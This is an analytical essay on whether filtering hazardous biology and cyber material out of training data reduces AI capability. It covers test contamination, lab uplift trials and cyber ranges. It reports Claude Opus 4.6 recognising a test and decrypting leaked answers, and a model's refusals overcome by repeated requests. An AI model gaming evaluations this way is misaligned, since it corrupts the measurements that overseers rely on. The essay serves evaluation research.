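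The commenter's argument holds only if the developer controls the running model. A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that nobody has that control over an open-weight model after its release, so developers still need measures such as filtering. The argument also requires monitoring that works almost every time. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in a hundred, it helps that the model receiving the request lacks the knowledge to answer, particularly when it can't search either.

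The reply also suggested a way to reduce the harm to science. A developer could train the general model on filtered data, then train a copy further on the removed documents and offer that copy only to registered biologists. O'Brien and colleagues had made a similar proposal to let trusted users' models consult a database of the removed texts.

Little public evidence exists on how well filtering works at Anthropic's scale. The researcher asked how thorough the company's filter was, whether harmless biology had replaced the deleted documents, and whether the tests were textbook questions or longer tasks written by experts. Wei's post included no figures. Anthropic's published experiment, by Chen and colleagues, had seemed more promising, but its only reported result was the modest drop on multiple-choice questions.

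*Deep Ignorance* argues in a footnote that where a model could find the removed knowledge online, it would probably add little, because a person could run the same search without it. O'Brien has since called this a failure of foresight. He wrote in autumn 2026 that he had been thinking of the chatbots of summer 2025. He said that even though he can program, he now gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

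His change of mind weakens the case for relying on filtering alone. Unlike a search engine, an agent can read quickly, combine sources and keep trying, and a subject filter removes none of these abilities. But this is only one programmer's experience, and agents are strongest at programming. A laboratory trial described below tested the same point in biology, with models from mid-2025.

### Reworded questions in the training data

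Public tests also have derivative texts. Papers quote the questions, students post solutions, and exam websites reword them. A model trained on these pages can answer the questions without having learned much else about the subject. Suppose an examiner tests 20 out of a thousand facts about mosses, and someone publishes the questions and answers. A model that learns only those 20 facts will score 100% after learning 2% of the material.

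Developers mostly look for leaked test questions by matching strings. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated any shared run of 13 tokens as a leak. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that rewording easily gets past such checks. They had a language model rephrase the questions of three well-known tests until n-gram matching no longer detected them, then trained Llama models on the rephrased questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% after training on a version with both the questions and the answer options reworded. On a test of school mathematics, it rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Translating the questions into Chinese also worked.

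These models were trained many times on a reworded copy of the whole test, which no web crawl would cause by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched real training data for *semantic duplicates*, texts that look different from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. The search covered all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming competitions.

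The Olmo team had already cleaned the data with the usual methods. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' cleaning procedures on the duplicates they had found, and none removed more than 6.5%. Together, the procedures removed 10.9% of the duplicates for the competition problems and 0.6% of those for MBPP. String matching therefore does about as badly at protecting a test as it does at removing a paraphrased fact, and for the same reason.

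In a further experiment, they added reworded versions of half the questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, to the training data of three models. Each question had four versions among 10,000 training examples, about the rate they had estimated for real data. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the questions than models trained without the reworded versions. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the model trained without them got worse. Keeping some questions secret may therefore protect a test less than hoped if they resemble the leaked ones.

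Biology questions are probably less vulnerable to that effect, because knowing the answer to one factual question seldom helps with the next, whereas MuSR's puzzles share a method. That fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that practice on other multiple-choice questions barely raised their models' biology scores.

It is also hard to say what counts as a leak when test questions are factual. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that matches similar as well as identical wording, and lists 36 test questions that only this looser search flagged. One match is a passage explaining that charges in a direct-current circuit flow in one direction, which could come from any physics textbook. The passage contaminates a test of reasoning, but for someone checking whether a model lacks a fact, it is where the model learned that fact.

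Filtering out a subject also removes leaked test questions about it. The unfiltered model may then have trained on reworded test questions that the filtered model never saw, and some of the gap between their scores would come from having seen those questions rather than from wider knowledge. This risk is greatest when the test is older than the training data.

### Answers found during a test

Models that can search may also come across the answers while taking a test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. The model found pages containing both the question and the correct answer for almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, and it answered about 97% of those questions correctly. Google's commercial research tool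 found such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another old set.

But most of the model's gain from searching did not come from leaks. On MedXpertQA, a newer and harder set, its score rose from 28.5% without search to 40.6% with it, and Wang and colleagues detected leaked answers for only 23 of the 2,450 questions. Their detector misses some leaks, but it would have to miss most of them for leaks to explain a 12-point gain. The model seems to have improved mainly by finding medical information and using it, the ability that Wei and his critics disagree about.

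A model may even search for a test's answers itself. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and posts on GitHub. In two cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably taking a test, identified which one, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them.

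Anthropic later corrected the model's scores. For the multi-agent version, an improved check flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A model that finds a leaked answer therefore may not have needed it, and the only way to tell is to repeat the test without the leak.

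### Questions about laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments, which is harder than recalling facts about them. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model, an open model designed for programming, scored roughly as well as human experts, although other open models did as well as it or better.

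Such a test comes closer to measuring skill than WMDP-Bio does, but the answer options still reveal some information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a participant with no background in the subject described working on the virology questions without a language model. The participant searched papers, then reasoned towards an answer from the limits set by the choices, much as in a logic puzzle. Another participant, taking a molecular biology test with a model's help, asked the model for a procedure and checked which of the options appeared in it.

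Some questions that seem to test troubleshooting may test recall instead. The same preparedness report describes ProtocolQA, a set of 82 questions in which a step in a published laboratory protocol has been changed or deleted and the model must say how to correct the procedure. A model that remembers the original could notice the change without understanding why the step matters. Removing the protocol and its copies from the training data would lower that model's score, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it had lost a skill.

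A laboratory is a much better place to test skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, including handling a pipette and growing cells. Participants received objectives but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off.

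Three of the tasks formed the core of a longer workflow. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. A larger share of people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could still be due to chance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

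In the summer of 2025, laboratory novices given a model and ordinary web search did at most modestly better than those given web search alone, as O'Brien and colleagues had predicted in a footnote. This result bears directly on the argument that a person could search without the model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of what they lacked had to be seen. But today's models are far stronger, and the participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the ones they had, which often produced incorrect DNA sequences for one task.

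The trial also can't show what filtering would change, because nobody in it used a filtered model. If the novices gained little from models that had presumably learned much biology, removing some of it could hardly have made a measurable difference. A model that scores well above chance on WMDP-Bio may therefore not help much in a laboratory, and a filter that cuts the score may not reduce practical risk by a similar amount.

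### Networks and software without a write-up

Cyber tests can measure skill more directly, since the model can carry out the whole task on a computer. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that established tests often depend on documented vulnerabilities, artificial targets or known solutions. A model that has trained on a write-up of the vulnerability, or can find one, may be repeating someone else's attack.

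Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, built FrontierCyber around current, ordinary software and hardware with no planted flaws and no published way to break in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newer model does much better than its predecessor.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
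| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

AISI made a similar change to its cyber ranges, which had earlier contained deliberate weaknesses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended simulated company network with no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute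 had not seen on its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup mistake gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. These are good reasons not to assume that the model would do as well against a real company. They hardly affect whether the result can be explained by recall, because the network was new and the model can't have read how to break into it.

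A success on Zero Energy therefore rules out the simplest explanation, that the model remembered a solution. It doesn't show whether the skill came from security write-ups or from ordinary programming, and neither did Moonshot's comparison.

### Absent or withheld

A model may fail a test because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't show it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers that block the answers. A refusal can therefore produce the same score as a gap in knowledge, but only the gap is likely to remain once somebody gets past the refusal. Evaluators have to remove as many reasons for withholding answers as they can before they interpret a failure.

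AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mainly ones about working out how a program functions without its source code. It complied after the evaluators repeated the requests a few times. Counting each refusal as a failure would have underestimated what the model could do.

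A model can also fail a long task despite having all the knowledge it needs. AISI notes that when a model stalls partway through a range, the record of its progress doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan and carry out a long attack. The institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A developer who filtered out cyber material and then saw a model stall could not attribute the stall to the filter without checking whether the model could complete the same step as a separate task.

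Stronger elicitation can mislead in the other direction. O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways of drawing biology knowledge out of their filtered models, such as putting 16 solved questions in the prompt. They also altered the models' internal activity, using adjustments tuned on 32 other questions. These adjustments were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but not on the completion test. The researchers suspect that the adjustments had taught the models to exploit the answer options. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice result might have concluded that the filter had left the knowledge in place.

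Further training on the subject can similarly mislead, because it can teach a model the answers as well as reveal those it already knew. Training on unrelated text, as in *Deep Ignorance*, avoids this problem, and so does Deeb and Roger's method of retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others. Neither method is much use for testing a skill such as hacking, because almost any practice in programming improves it.

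If any of these methods brings out an answer that the model could not have guessed or looked up, the model had the knowledge. If none does, a better method might still succeed, and O'Brien and colleagues say that their own attacks set only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The best evidence that a filtered model lacks the knowledge comes from using the same elicitation methods on it and on an otherwise identical unfiltered model. If only the unfiltered model answers, the filtered one is unlikely to be withholding the knowledge, provided that neither has learned to refuse. Outside evaluators can make this comparison with the *Deep Ignorance* models, which anyone can download, but not with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot released only the version trained without the cyber material.
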